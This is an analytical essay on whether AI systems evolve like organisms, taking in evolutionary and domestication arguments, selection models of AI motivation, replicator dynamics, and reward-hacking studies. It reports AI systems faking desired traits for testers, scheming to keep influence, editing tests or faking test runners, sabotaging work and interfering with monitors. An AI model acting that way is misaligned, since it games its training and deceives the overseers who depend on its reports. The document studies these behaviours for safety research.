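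The direction of selection therefore depends on how often people catch misconduct and how heavily they punish it. Hendrycks allows for this by describing agents that break the law only if the fines don't exceed the profits, but he doesn't estimate the rate of detection or the size of the penalties. His prediction is far more plausible if generations take minutes, as he expects when AI systems design their successors, than at today's pace. Formal work has since incorporated Cowen's additions. In Lo and Zhao's model, for example, human supporters help decide which AI lineages keep running.

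### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks proves that AI evolves, but only in a sense too weak to support his prediction. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places evolving populations in an imaginary space with several dimensions. Populations near one corner are *paradigmatic* cases of Darwinian evolution, and those far from it are *marginal*. Human empires are marginal because they have no clear way of reproducing, although some grow at the expense of others. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply without mutating.

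One dimension is how faithful the copying is. Evolution needs copies accurate enough to preserve useful traits, but with occasional errors that supply new ones. A computer can copy a model almost perfectly, so new traits must come mainly from another source, and Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks doesn't identify it. If designers introduce new traits deliberately, AI moves away from the paradigm.

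Another is reproductive specialisation. In most animals, only eggs and sperm pass anything on to the next generation. The developer's stored weights for a language model are much like the eggs and sperm, and a running copy of the model is like the rest of the body. The separation is incomplete, because developers can train the next version on records of what the running copies did.

A *fitness landscape* is a map that gives each possible design a height according to how well it does. A population can climb a smooth landscape in many small steps, because a small change in design makes a small difference to success. On a rugged landscape, a small change can be ruinous, and the population may get stuck on a low hill. Engineers can avoid getting stuck by jumping to a new design, as AI developers often do. Evolution is also more Darwinian when success depends on an individual's own features rather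 than on luck or position, so a model's spread is less Darwinian if it happens mainly because the developer is rich.

Inheritance can be *vertical*, from parents to offspring, or *horizontal*, between members of the same generation. AI developers constantly borrow from each other, especially when they publish their models' weights. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lines of descent mix.

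Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw the opposite lesson from the same fact. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains, bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by taking up resistance genes from different bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. An AI system might likewise find and incorporate code that helps it survive. This horizontal transfer makes it hard to say which bacterium descends from which, but it doesn't stop selection for resistance. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel similarly argues that what gets copied in AI can be a trait or a pattern of weights, rather than a whole model, if it makes the models containing it more likely to be copied. Tangled descent is therefore a good reason to doubt that whole models evolve as animals do, but harmful traits could still spread.

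Boudry and Friederich treat direction by intelligent agents as the most important dimension. Designers can steer both the supply of new variants and, more importantly, the choice among them. Lewontin's conditions don't cover either kind of steering.

### Domestication

This silence leads to their main objection to Hendrycks, that he changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, then predicts that they will be selfish because natural selection usually produces selfishness. But it usually does so when it is *blind*, meaning that no one chooses the survivors with an aim in mind. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from mating. Those dogs also meet Lewontin's definition, because they vary, inherit traits and reproduce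 at different rates.

Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control of reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. By this standard AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People decided what to build, test and release when they made GPT-5, whereas natural selection would have required GPT-4 to compete in the wild and make slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich expect people to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. People breed cocker spaniels because they like cute dogs, and saying that the spaniels' genes manipulate people by making the dogs cute is a roundabout way of describing the same thing.

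The objection is fair, because Hendrycks must show what the selectors want before he can conclude from Lewontin's three conditions that AI will be selfish. But he does try to show this, by arguing that competition makes companies want effective systems more than safe ones, and the objection doesn't refute that argument.

Boudry and Friederich also stress that domestication does not guarantee safety. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. This matters for the objection that AI lacks the selection that made organisms powerful. Cattle are very numerous but have almost no power, because farmers want milk and meat from them. An army or a trading firm, however, wants its AI systems to win. Selection could therefore give even a perfectly domesticated AI system a good deal of power, if its breeders wanted it to have that power on their behalf.

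An AI system might work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with enough awareness of its situation would try this, but they reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deceit can't explain where the selfishness comes from. For natural selection to produce this selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without designers noticing and correcting it.

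The reply shows that deception can't create selfishness from nothing. The reply is weaker if some selfish habits arise in another way, such as by imitation of human writing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate versions have a harmful habit and 80 of those reveal it in tests. Testers who reject the 80 leave 20 harmful versions among 920, which cuts the share from 10% to about 2%. But all 20 hide the habit, and if developers build the next generation from the survivors, they may strengthen the hiding.

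### Planes and reactors

If several companies are racing each other, competition may prevent all of them from breeding AI for safety. Boudry and Friederich answer with aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a serious failure can ruin them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security lapses and led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Critics also expected competition to erode standards in nuclear power, but it is now among the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy.

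These cases refute the idea that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they may not be good models for AI. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, so customers have a strong reason to care and can easily tell which airline failed. If an AI system quietly breaks the law for the company that uses it, that company benefits and somebody else is harmed. Liability laws and regulators can correct for this, as they do with polluting factories, but then the safety comes from them rather than from customers' preferences.

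Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. First, regulators can list all the ways a reactor might fail, but AI has too many uses for them to do the same. They think the range of uses may even help, because it will expose AI systems to many kinds of testing. Second, AI systems are opaque, even to their designers. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing what genes were. That is true, but breeders had accidents, and potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties.

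### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the contrast between controlled and uncontrolled evolution, which they call breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but doubt that control will last. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists some of their breeder examples. One is Promptbreeder, which improves the instructions given to language models by repeated variation and selection. Another is AutoML-Zero, which started from basic arithmetic operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

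Their best-known example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no goal. Parasites appeared that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

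In an abstract reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and manipulation in such settings, even in very simple systems. Tierra is strong evidence for this because nobody could have trained its programs on human writing or given them human motives. However, its programs copied themselves from the start, so it can't show how a system that people copy would begin to copy itself.

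The dangers also don't depend on high intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore think the critical point is when AI systems become able to evolve greater complexity, which could happen well before they match people at every mental task.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers four objections to the comparison between AI development and domestication. One objection is that the comparison presumes a central authority over copying. Critics argue that when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter it cheaply, and thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors decide which variants do well. They think this resembles ecology more than farming.

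Boudry answers that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, often through unconscious decisions. He adds that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish, since different people breed for different things.

He is right about blindness, but he understates how much breeders' wishes can overlap. One person may want an AI system that writes adverts and another may want one that trades shares, but both may want a system that is persistent, persuasive and good at getting round obstacles. Over many generations, the effects of their differing preferences could largely cancel out while the effects of their shared preferences accumulate. Hendrycks's argument depends on such shared preferences.

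Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that selection continues after the developer has finished. A company may select for docility, but an online platform may then favour variants that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour variants that evade filters. Boudry grants that this can do harm, as cigarette makers did when they designed their products to be addictive, but he insists that the harm comes from human intentions such as profit, not from blind evolution. That distinction is important for deciding whom to blame or regulate, but it matters much less to whether AI systems face selection that favours harmful traits, because the traits spread either way.

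### Breeding for intelligence

The third and strongest objection is that AI developers breed for cognitive ability, whereas farmers breed for traits that don't help an organism escape, such as the colour of fur, the taste of milk or the size of corn cobs. People stay in control of animals largely because people are cleverer. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

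Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess programs for greater ability for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but have become no harder to control. He concludes that a desire for dominance doesn't come with cognitive ability, and arises only if someone programs it or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it.

Chess is a poor test, though, because skill at chess, unlike skill at persuasion or programming, doesn't help a program deceive its owner or break into a computer. The objection is also partly about what AI systems can do, while Boudry's reply is about what they want. A bull is strong enough to hurt a farmer, so the farmer relies on its temper and on a fence. If developers kept making AI systems better at getting past safeguards, they would depend more and more on what the systems want.

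The Price equation makes the disagreement more exact. Let c be an AI system's cognitive ability and e its evasiveness, meaning how much it tends to escape control. Suppose a system's relative fitness rises with ability at a rate a and falls with evasiveness at a rate b, because people reject evasive systems. If copying is perfect, the change in average evasiveness in one generation is

Δē = a × Cov(c, e) − b × Var(e)

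where Var(e), the variance, measures how widely systems differ in evasiveness. If we measure both traits on scales where the variance is 1, the covariance becomes the ordinary correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, evasiveness rises by 0.05 per generation. If people reject evasive systems more firmly, so that b = 0.15, it falls by 0.05.

On this reading, Boudry's chess programs show that the correlation can be zero. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it is well above zero for general AI systems. Boudry's other evidence concerns b. It comes from his answer to the fourth objection, that current models already deceive people and so make it harder to tell which systems are safe. He says AI companies respond to deception by retraining their models and selecting against it. He also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies to build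 better tools for *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Models have accordingly scored better on alignment tests. But b depends on the evasiveness people can detect, and better scores can't show how much evasiveness goes undetected.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It keeps an archive of AI agents that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests whether the new version can do something useful and interesting. Because the agents are programmers, a better agent can also be better at improving the system.

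As Boudry reads the work, people decide which agents reproduce, because people chose the tests. The agents have to fix software bugs from a set of tasks called SWE-bench and solve coding challenges from another, Polyglot. Their scores largely determine which of them produce offspring. Boudry therefore counts the machine as domesticated, and he is right on his definition, because no agent in it reproduces outside the experiment or escapes the criteria that people set.

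However, the machine shows how little the breeder may have to do. People set the tests, then AI produces the variants and a program sorts them. A dog breeder can reject a puppy for a fault that wasn't on any list, but an automatic test rejects only what it measures, and it rewards any way of getting a high score, including ways its designers would have disliked. If the designers replaced the coding tests with money earned from the public, people would still have chosen the criterion, but the outcome would depend on whatever persuades people to pay. That one change would bring the system much closer to an ecosystem.

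Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators deal with such intermediate cases by checking an AI system for five properties: (1) it can create new instances of itself; (2) its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in its successors; (3) it has a way to produce variation; (4) rewards, benchmarks or markets select among the variants; and (5) it has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud computers. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least properties 2, 3 and 4, and it creates new agents automatically under human rules. It runs in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, which limits property 5. This suggests that much of the safety of such experiments comes from the sandbox and the choice of tests.

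Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep records of the agents' descent and to bar them from acquiring cloud computers on their own. Their list is more useful to a regulator than the contrast between breeders and ecosystems, because the regulator can apply it without deciding which category a system fits.

### The exchange of letters

The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI* in April 2026 and a commentary on it by Boudry that summer. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but thought *Evolvable AI* overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their paper in the same journal that summer. Their *Reply to Boudry* argued that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts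 consider possible. They were alarmed that Hendrycks, an AI safety expert, and their own team, which includes a leading theorist of evolution, had reached similar intuitions.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the team had read Hendrycks and used his arguments. Boudry attacks the precautionary principle itself. He argues that precaution can also do harm, and blames it for premature deaths from air pollution where fear of nuclear power kept fossil fuels in use. But he allows that a special rule may be justified for catastrophes that can't be undone, which are what the other side fears.

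Müller and colleagues added that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepted this and repeated that dog breeders were in the same position. The comparison supports his case less than he suggests, because a dog with a rare hidden fault may bite someone, while a fault in an AI model is present in every copy, and there may be millions of copies.

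The paper also cited tests in which AI systems copied themselves as a sign that the step from breeding to an ecosystem is near, though it acknowledged that evolution hadn't produced this ability. The ability would still matter, because Boudry defines AI as domesticated when people control its reproduction.

By this stage the two sides largely agreed on what to do first. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, although he thinks someone will probably release them eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, with tame AI systems hunting the feral ones. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. That goes much further than a ban on release and would be hard to combine with publishing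 models' weights.

Hendrycks disagrees with Boudry more than they do. All of them accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that feral AI would be dangerous. But Hendrycks thinks ordinary competition is enough to favour selfish systems, even while people are formally in charge. If so, control over copying would not solve the problem, because the people in control would choose selfish ones.

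They also disagree about what happens when AI systems choose their own successors. Hendrycks expects people to lose influence over the next generation once AI systems run its development. Boudry and Friederich reply that intelligent systems would plan their own development, so selection still wouldn't be blind. They may well be right, but foresight alone doesn't make domestication reassuring. Dogs became tame because breeders wanted tame dogs, and an AI system that breeds its own successors might select for something else.

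## The case that training is itself the selection

Reinforcement learning may be a form of selection that people who defend premise 2 overlook. It changes an AI model in much the way a trainer changes a dog. The trainer doesn't decide which dogs have puppies, but she gives a treat for sitting and none for jumping up, and the dog sits more often. Premise 2 says that nothing comparable to natural selection removes failing AI systems after deployment. Even if that is true, training has by then put the model through an enormous number of attempts at tasks, strengthening the rules that scored well and weakening those that scored badly. A newborn animal's instincts also come from selection that took place before its birth.

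### Patterns that gain and lose influence

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) set out this view in detail in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a model's decisions as the combined result of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the model that affect its actions, often only in certain situations. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it grab any rubbish that appears near the centre of its camera's view.

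A pattern's *influence* is how much the model's actions depend on it across many contexts. One rough way to measure it is to disable the pattern and see how far the probabilities of the model's actions shift. If the robot grabs a can 90% of the time with the pattern and 50% of the time without it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, is about 0.51. It would be zero if disabling the pattern changed nothing. On this account, selection means that a pattern gains influence because of the behaviour it causes, which doesn't require anything to be born or die.

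Some patterns are *motivations*, which favour actions that the model expects to bring about a particular result. The term is broader here than it is for people, so a tendency to make sure every opening bracket in a program is closed would count.

Mallen and Shlegeris predict which patterns a finished model will have from each pattern's fitness, meaning how much its behaviour leads to its own selection. They also account for everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely, such as the habits a model picked up from human text before reinforcement learning began. They compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a starting probability and new evidence together determine the result.

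To work out fitness, they draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, a model learning to write code takes actions that affect how many tests the code passes and how well a second AI model rates the answer. These two results add up to the reward. A higher reward gives the patterns behind the actions more influence, which carries over into deployment. The arrows then lead to the effects of influence in deployment, such as long-term power and whatever someone might use it for. A pattern's fitness depends on how strongly the actions it produces in training lead, along these arrows, to its own influence in deployment.

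Training can strengthen a motivation that doesn't aim at reward, as long as the same behavior achieves its aim and earns reward. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If passing the tests is the best way to get one, training will strengthen that motivation. But if the model can get the number by editing the log file, without changing the reward that training uses, doing so won't strengthen the motivation.

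### Three motivations with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motivation that can reach the maximum fitness in their graph. *Fitness-seekers* aim at selection itself, or at something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. *Schemers* aim at something that follows from selection. A schemer that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would need power, so it would behave well in training in order to reach deployment with its influence intact. *Optimal kludges* combine several motivations, none of which would earn the full reward alone. (A kludge is an engineer's word for a clumsy assembly that works.)

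If these models all earn the same reward, training won't select between them, but they could behave very differently afterwards. A schemer would try to gain power whenever it safely could. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever seemed likely to earn a good score, which makes it easier to control. Developers could also expose some fitness-seekers by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. A model that only wants reward would take the offer, while one that wants influence in deployment would refuse it to avoid retraining.

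Schemers also have handicaps. A schemer might pass up reward for a chance to escape, or mistake a trap for a real opportunity and lose its influence. Scheming doesn't require one fixed goal, either. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its own long-run harmlessness in others.

The motivation that developers intended is missing from the list because it leads to the maximum score only if the scoring is perfect. If some tests contain mistakes, a model that also passes those tests will score higher than one that only writes correct code.

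### Heuristic bundles and varied training

An optimal kludge can be a bundle of heuristics that training has tuned until it scores as well as any planner could. Each heuristic needs to correlate with high reward only in the situations that trigger it, so it can be a habit or a prohibition with no goal behind it. Anthropic researchers have trained a model that games its rewards when coding but behaves well in conversation. A collection of local rules can do as well as a system with a single goal, which supports the precedent of organisms and firms in this respect.

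Mallen and Shlegeris nevertheless doubt that very piecemeal bundles will last. A model has no rule for an unfamiliar kind of task, but it may still be able to work out what would score well. If it can, a general motivation to score well produces the right action, and training strengthens that motivation with each new kind of task. They compare this with how language models learn general patterns of language in preference to memorising particular texts, although a reader pointed out that larger models also memorise more of their training text.

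Variety can have a large effect. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, and a general motivation drives 1% of the attempts at each, while separate local rules drive the rest. If everything the model learns about the general motivation carries over between tasks, that motivation gets as much practice in total as a rule that drives every attempt at one kind of task. With 10 kinds of task, it would get a tenth as much.

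*Physics of RL* (2026) models this idea mathematically, with reasoning about reward competing against local rules that score well without it. On a single task, reasoning about reward wins if it starts out more effective and the local rule doesn't improve too fast, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the local rule. With many tasks, it wins once training is varied enough, provided it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local rules do. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be.

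These results depend on strong assumptions. The model sorts every attempt into one of two classes and assumes that practice at one way of working never helps with the other. A reader also objected that it leaves out the effort that reasoning about reward takes. If that reasoning only works by drawing on local skills, improving those skills directly might work better. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments to measure these quantities. Until someone runs them, the model is a reason to take the argument seriously but shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

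There are also reasons to expect bundles of heuristics to survive. Developers may calculate reward in only a handful of ways, in which case one motivation for each would be enough. Following a local rule is also faster than reasoning about what will score well. If training favors general motivations instead, advanced AI systems won't be heuristic bundles, and the success of bacteria will provide little evidence about them, but that won't make them any safer.

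Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to reach maximum fitness in practice. Many models finish reinforcement learning without using tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. The order of events may also matter, since a model that gets caught cheating a few times early on may never discover a subtler version of the same trick. Counting the possible motivations seems to favour schemers, because almost any long-term goal could lead to scheming. A reader replied that such counting is worthless without knowing which motivations neural networks tend to learn.

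In May 2026 Mallen clarified that the model's most important omission is a system's own reflection on what it wants, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen also compared AI systems with people, whose motives depend heavily on culture as well as on the selection of their ancestors. Mallen expected AI motivations to keep changing in deployment as systems gain memory and communicate more. If so, behavioural selection explains an AI system's initial motivations better than its later ones.

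### The replicator equation

For some methods of learning, the comparison with natural selection is mathematically exact. Biologists use the *replicator equation* to describe a population in which each type grows or shrinks according to how well it does. In the form that Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, give, with different symbols, it reads:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

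Here pᵢ is the share of type i in the population, rᵢ is its payoff, and r̄ is the average payoff, weighted by the shares. The left side is the rate at which the share changes. A type with an above-average payoff gains share at a rate proportional to the share it already has. If every type has a trait value z, the average of z changes at the rate Cov(r, z), which corresponds to the selection term in the Price equation. The transmission term is zero because each type copies itself perfectly.

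To apply the equation to one learner, let pᵢ be the probability that it follows rule i, and rᵢ the average reward for doing so. *Cross learning* is a simple method for choosing among a fixed set of rules. After following rule j and receiving a reward r between 0 and 1, the learner raises the probability of rule j by α × r × (1 − pⱼ), where α is a small step size. It lowers the probability of every other rule i by α × r × pᵢ, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

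The probability of rule i therefore rises when the learner happens to follow it and falls when it follows something else. Averaging over both possibilities gives

average change in pᵢ = α × [pᵢrᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ × (sum of pⱼrⱼ over the other rules)] = α × pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

which is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, compared learning with biological evolution in this way and gave conditions under which the two coincide in continuous time. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the result for two learners playing a game: as the step size approaches zero, their path converges to the one that the replicator equation predicts.

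Suppose a learner follows rule A with probability 0.1 and rule B with probability 0.9, where A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0.5. The average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so under the replicator equation A's probability grows at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.045. With Cross learning and a step size of 0.1, using A once raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.19, and using B once lowers it to 0.095. The learner uses A a tenth of the time, so A's probability after one step averages 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.1045. The average increase of 0.0045 is the step size times the replicator equation's rate of 0.045.

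Developers of neural networks more often use *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the network in whatever direction raises the expected reward fastest. In a simple version, each rule has an adjustable number ηᵢ, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities by making pᵢ proportional to e raised to the power ηᵢ. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that the result depends on how the method measures the size of a step. *Natural* policy gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change. Each ηᵢ then grows at the rate rᵢ, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. Ordinary policy gradient measures the step by how much the numbers themselves change, which gives

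dηᵢ/dt = pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

This looks like the replicator equation, but it describes the adjustable number rather than the probability. The growth of a rule's probability therefore has an extra factor of pᵢ, as Hennes and colleagues had also found. A rare rule grows slowly both because there is little of it to grow and because the learner seldom tries it. The table gives the results for the same two rewards, 1 for A and 0.5 for B, with time in units for which the equations hold as written.

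| | Replicator equation or natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth of A, starting at 10% | 0.045 | 0.0081 |
| Time for A to go from 10% to 50% | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Time for A to go from 1% to 50% | 9.2 | 108 |

A developer could shorten all the times in a column by taking bigger steps, so the important comparison is within each column. Starting at 1% instead of 10% roughly doubles the time under the replicator equation, but multiplies it by about eight under ordinary policy gradient.

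This difference can affect whether a model learns to cheat. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and can always earn the full reward by cheating. Suppose it starts by failing in 80% of attempts, working honestly in 19% and cheating in 1%. The average reward is 0.19 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.162. Under the replicator equation, cheating would grow faster in proportion to its share. Under ordinary policy gradient, the adjustable number for honest work rises about 14 times as fast as the one for cheating, so honest work's lead over cheating grows. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the rules with the highest reward always win in the end, but training may stop long before then.

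They also prove that if two rules earn the same top reward, the more common one increases relative to the other throughout training. In practice, chance also matters, because developers train on a limited sample of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, rules that began equal often ended up far apart because one happened to come up more often in the first few steps. This closely resembles genetic drift, the effect of luck on which genes spread in a small population.

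### Two policies called Alice and Bob

These equations assume that the competing rules stay fixed while their probabilities change. In a real network the rules share weights, so training can also alter the rules themselves. Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether a language model could still behave roughly as the equations predict.

Researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions in two ways. As "Alice", it answered correctly when the question carried the label A and refused when the label was B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. The model used each name about half the time. The researchers then gave it reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions with label A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions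 with label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. In a larger version with 20 policies, each of which answered under three of six labels, training on three labels selected the one policy that answered under all three.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work by selecting among patterns a model already has. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers had built in the patterns and named them. The experiment also shows that selection can be narrow. Bob was as good at the questions as Alice, and training removed him only because he refused under the label that happened to come up.

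### Where training and natural selection differ

Training rewards scores rather than power in the world. Natural selection doesn't reward power directly either, since a bacterium's rules spread because they lead to more bacteria. But an organism usually needs food, space and safety to reproduce, so rules for securing them are closely tied to reproductive success. A model, by contrast, can get full marks on a closed coding exercise without acquiring anything. By the covariance formula, training strengthens a rule for gathering resources only as far as it covaries with higher scores. That covariance may be close to zero for exam questions and large for tasks such as running a business or finding enough computing power for a big calculation. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that gathering resources within a coding task could be a step towards reward. How well the precedent fits therefore depends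 on what developers train models to do.

Training also works by credit assignment rather than death, a contrast Drexler draws too. It weakens the particular patterns that led to a failure and can keep the good ones, whereas an animal that dies before breeding passes on none of its genes, good or bad.

But training selects only on behaviour. Geodesic describes two patterns that act identically in training, one from a wish to help and the other from a wish for high reward. They earn the same reward, so their starting proportions and luck determine which dominates, even if only one would behave well outside training. Natural selection doesn't select on motives directly either, but it keeps testing organisms in the world where they live, so a difference that matters there will eventually affect how many offspring they leave.

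Patterns that lose influence may also come back, unlike extinct species, because the softmax formula never reduces a probability to zero. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model from three policies that stopped answering questions dated after 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. At first the 2024 policy produced 78% of the answers, and the 2026 policy had supplied only 5% of the examples. After training on questions from 2025, the 2025 policy produced 81% of the answers, and after training on questions from 2026, the 2026 policy produced 96%. Each round removed the failure it tested for but left the next one in place, and accuracy on questions from 2027 was zero throughout.

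Finally, most developers stop training when they freeze the weights for release, so a rule that fails in deployment stays in place until they test and retrain the next version. Defenders of premise 2 are right about this, but it matters less than it may seem, because rules can work well outside the environment that selected them. Rabbits evolved in Europe and overran much of Australia within decades, using habits they had brought with them, though many other introduced animals died out. A frozen model's success likewise depends on how closely its new surroundings resemble its old ones. If a system keeps learning in deployment, the same analysis can apply at each moment, according to one of the replies to readers of Mallen and Shlegeris.

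So training removes heuristics only if they fail at the tasks developers set. Premise 2 is therefore false for competence at those tasks but largely true for success in the wider world. The gap between that competence and wider success depends on how far habits rewarded in training carry over to other situations.

### How far rewarded shortcuts spread

Researchers have studied this through *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. For example, a coding model might change the tests so that they always pass. Rewarding such shortcuts could strengthen a broader pattern of misconduct, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

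*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the best-known study, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers told models about possible hacks, either in their instructions or by training them on invented documents about them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where the hacks worked. In unrelated tests, the models that had learned to hack pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work.

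Anthropic could reduce the problem by preventing the hacking, adding more varied safety training, or using *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. Inoculation prompting is the most relevant to the selection view because it leaves the hacks and their rewards in place, yet the misconduct spreads less. The reward alone therefore can't explain what spreads. Whether the model learns hacking as a permitted technique or as a kind of disobedience also seems to matter.

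Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study with four openly available models, two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They used competitive programming problems that allowed three hacks, such as making the program exit with a success signal before the tests ran. When the instructions described the hacks, all four models learned to hack under most settings. When about 70,000 invented documents described the hacks instead, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

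The wider misconduct was much less consistent. The average rate of misconduct over six tests was between 4.0% and 6.4% for the most misaligned models in the first version, and between 5.7% and 12.8% for the models that learned to hack in the version with documents. The model with the highest average framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test, which accounts for nearly 11 of its 12.8 percentage points. The documents alone also raised misconduct in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't explain all of it.

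Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and let the models find the hacks for themselves. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of coding tasks, many of which they had designed so that no single trick would work everywhere. GPT-OSS still found one, which was to replace the program that runs the test commands with a fake that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing this.

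Both models then hacked more often in tests they hadn't seen during training, including a chess game against a strong program. One new test is directly relevant to power because the model could speed up a calculation by taking more processors than the rules allowed. The trained model hacked this test more often as training went on, but mostly by working out the answers before the timer started. Training had made it more inclined to cheat without giving it any particular tendency to acquire resources.

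The cheating also had limits. The models usually tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed. In a maze task, they could have found the file that calculated the reward, but they seldom looked. When they did look, they exploited it. On the six tests from Anthropic's study, both models scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had done before training. On a standard set of questions for detecting emergent misalignment, the rates of misalignment were around 1%.

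Yudelson and Ivanov tried to provoke misconduct by telling the model during training that hacking was evil and that it must never hack. Hacking fell for a while and then recovered. The model never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts they read, and its behaviour in the other tests hardly changed.

They conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward or a bad character. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, this is a kludge, though far from an optimal one. Training had selected a bundle of heuristics that did well in familiar settings and produced little effort elsewhere. The bundle had little power, since power means success across many situations.

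It isn't clear why Anthropic's result was so different. The two models can become broadly misaligned, since both did when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples instead of using reinforcement learning. The invented documents may have taught Anthropic's models to associate hacking with a malicious character, but Anthropic and the UK institute also found some misconduct without the documents. The June experiment may also have used too little training, or tasks too close to ordinary software work. One reader said that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had failed and gone unpublished, which would make the effect look more dependable than it is. In another comment on the same post, OpenAI researchers reported that their model's misconduct didn't resemble emergent misalignment and that they had never seen it adopt a malicious persona.

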